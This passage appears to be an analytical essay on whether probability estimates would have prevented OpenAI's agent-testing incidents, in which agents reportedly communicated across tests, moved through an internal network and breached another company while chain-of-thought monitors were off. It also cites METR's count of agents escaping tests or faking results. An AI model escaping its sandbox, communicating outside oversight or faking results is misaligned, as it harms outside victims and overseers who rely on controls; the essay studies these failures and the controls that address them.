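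OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7 shows what this might add. As an illustration, suppose a safety case for resuming had depended on four claims:

- Agents can't reach the internet.
- Agents in separate tests can't communicate.
- Monitors will detect an escape.
- Staff will stop the run in time.

If we are 95% confident in each of the four claims, we can be at least 80% confident that all four hold, however they are linked, because the four 5% doubts add up to at most 20%. Littlewood and Povyakalo used this rule of adding doubts for software. If the claims were independent, the confidence would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Readers who saw only that every claim was "well supported" might not notice that there was almost a one in five chance that at least one was wrong.

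But breaking the case into claims would have helped more than assigning them probabilities. The second claim was already doubtful, because staff had seen agents communicate in May and June. The third was largely false, because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these tests. Anyone who asked whether the monitors were on would have found the gap without estimating a probability. Without that check, putting 95% next to the claim could have made it look more solid than it was.

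The case would also have been only as good as the information behind it. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, so a high figure for the first claim would have seemed reasonable too. Such figures would be useful in the long run, because reviewers could compare them with what happened after each decision to resume. Strigini's group proposes a similar comparison for aviation safety claims.

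### Would a number have stopped the tests?

Nearly all the repairs after the accidents were to controls, as Leveson would recommend, and the ones described here did not require estimating a probability. OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly, extended its monitoring and wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. One new rule requires responders to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, as ITPro reports, and added release tests that include a misconfigured task with no legitimate solution.

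An STPA of OpenAI's tests could have led to many of them beforehand. One unsafe control action would be "staff do not stop a run while its agents are communicating with other tests". It could happen because responders think the behavior is harmless, or because the people who saw it don't tell those who decide. Both seem to have happened. OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is good evidence for the control, although the company tuned its monitors with hindsight.

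The best time to ask for a probability estimate was June 27, when on-call staff decided to let the run continue. For example, if a breach of another company would have been 200 times as bad as stopping the run, stopping was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a breach by at least 0.5 percentage points. The staff knew that agents were using a message board and moving through the internal network, so a figure below 0.5 would have been hard to defend. Asking for an estimate might have made them consider outside victims. It would also have left a record for the leaders who took over on July 5.

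This is a fair argument for asking, but it doesn't prove that asking would have worked. On-call staff deal with many alerts, and someone who thinks an alert is routine can write "0.1%" as quickly as "no need to stop". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having both missed and failed to act on warnings. Asking for a number doesn't help when people miss a warning. When they see one but fail to act, the 30-minute rule addresses the problem more directly because it makes pausing the default.

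Even that rule depends on a rough estimate of how likely an alert is to be real. If one severe alert in 50 is real, and staff can't resolve any of them in time, they will pause 49 harmless runs for every dangerous one. That may be worthwhile for a test that could damage other companies, but not for one that couldn't. OpenAI can count its alerts, so after a few months it could set the threshold from data instead of opinion.

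An accident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic's review, which began two days after OpenAI disclosed the accident. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. A Bayesian would say that the news from OpenAI should have raised Anthropic's probability of a similar problem, and Anthropic acted as though it had, without anyone having to calculate anything. But before July 21, an estimate could have prompted the search only if someone had already doubted that the tests were offline.

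METR now wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. Investigations could identify the controls that failed in each case. Estimating how often such failures occur would also require companies to publish how many evaluations they ran without a failure.
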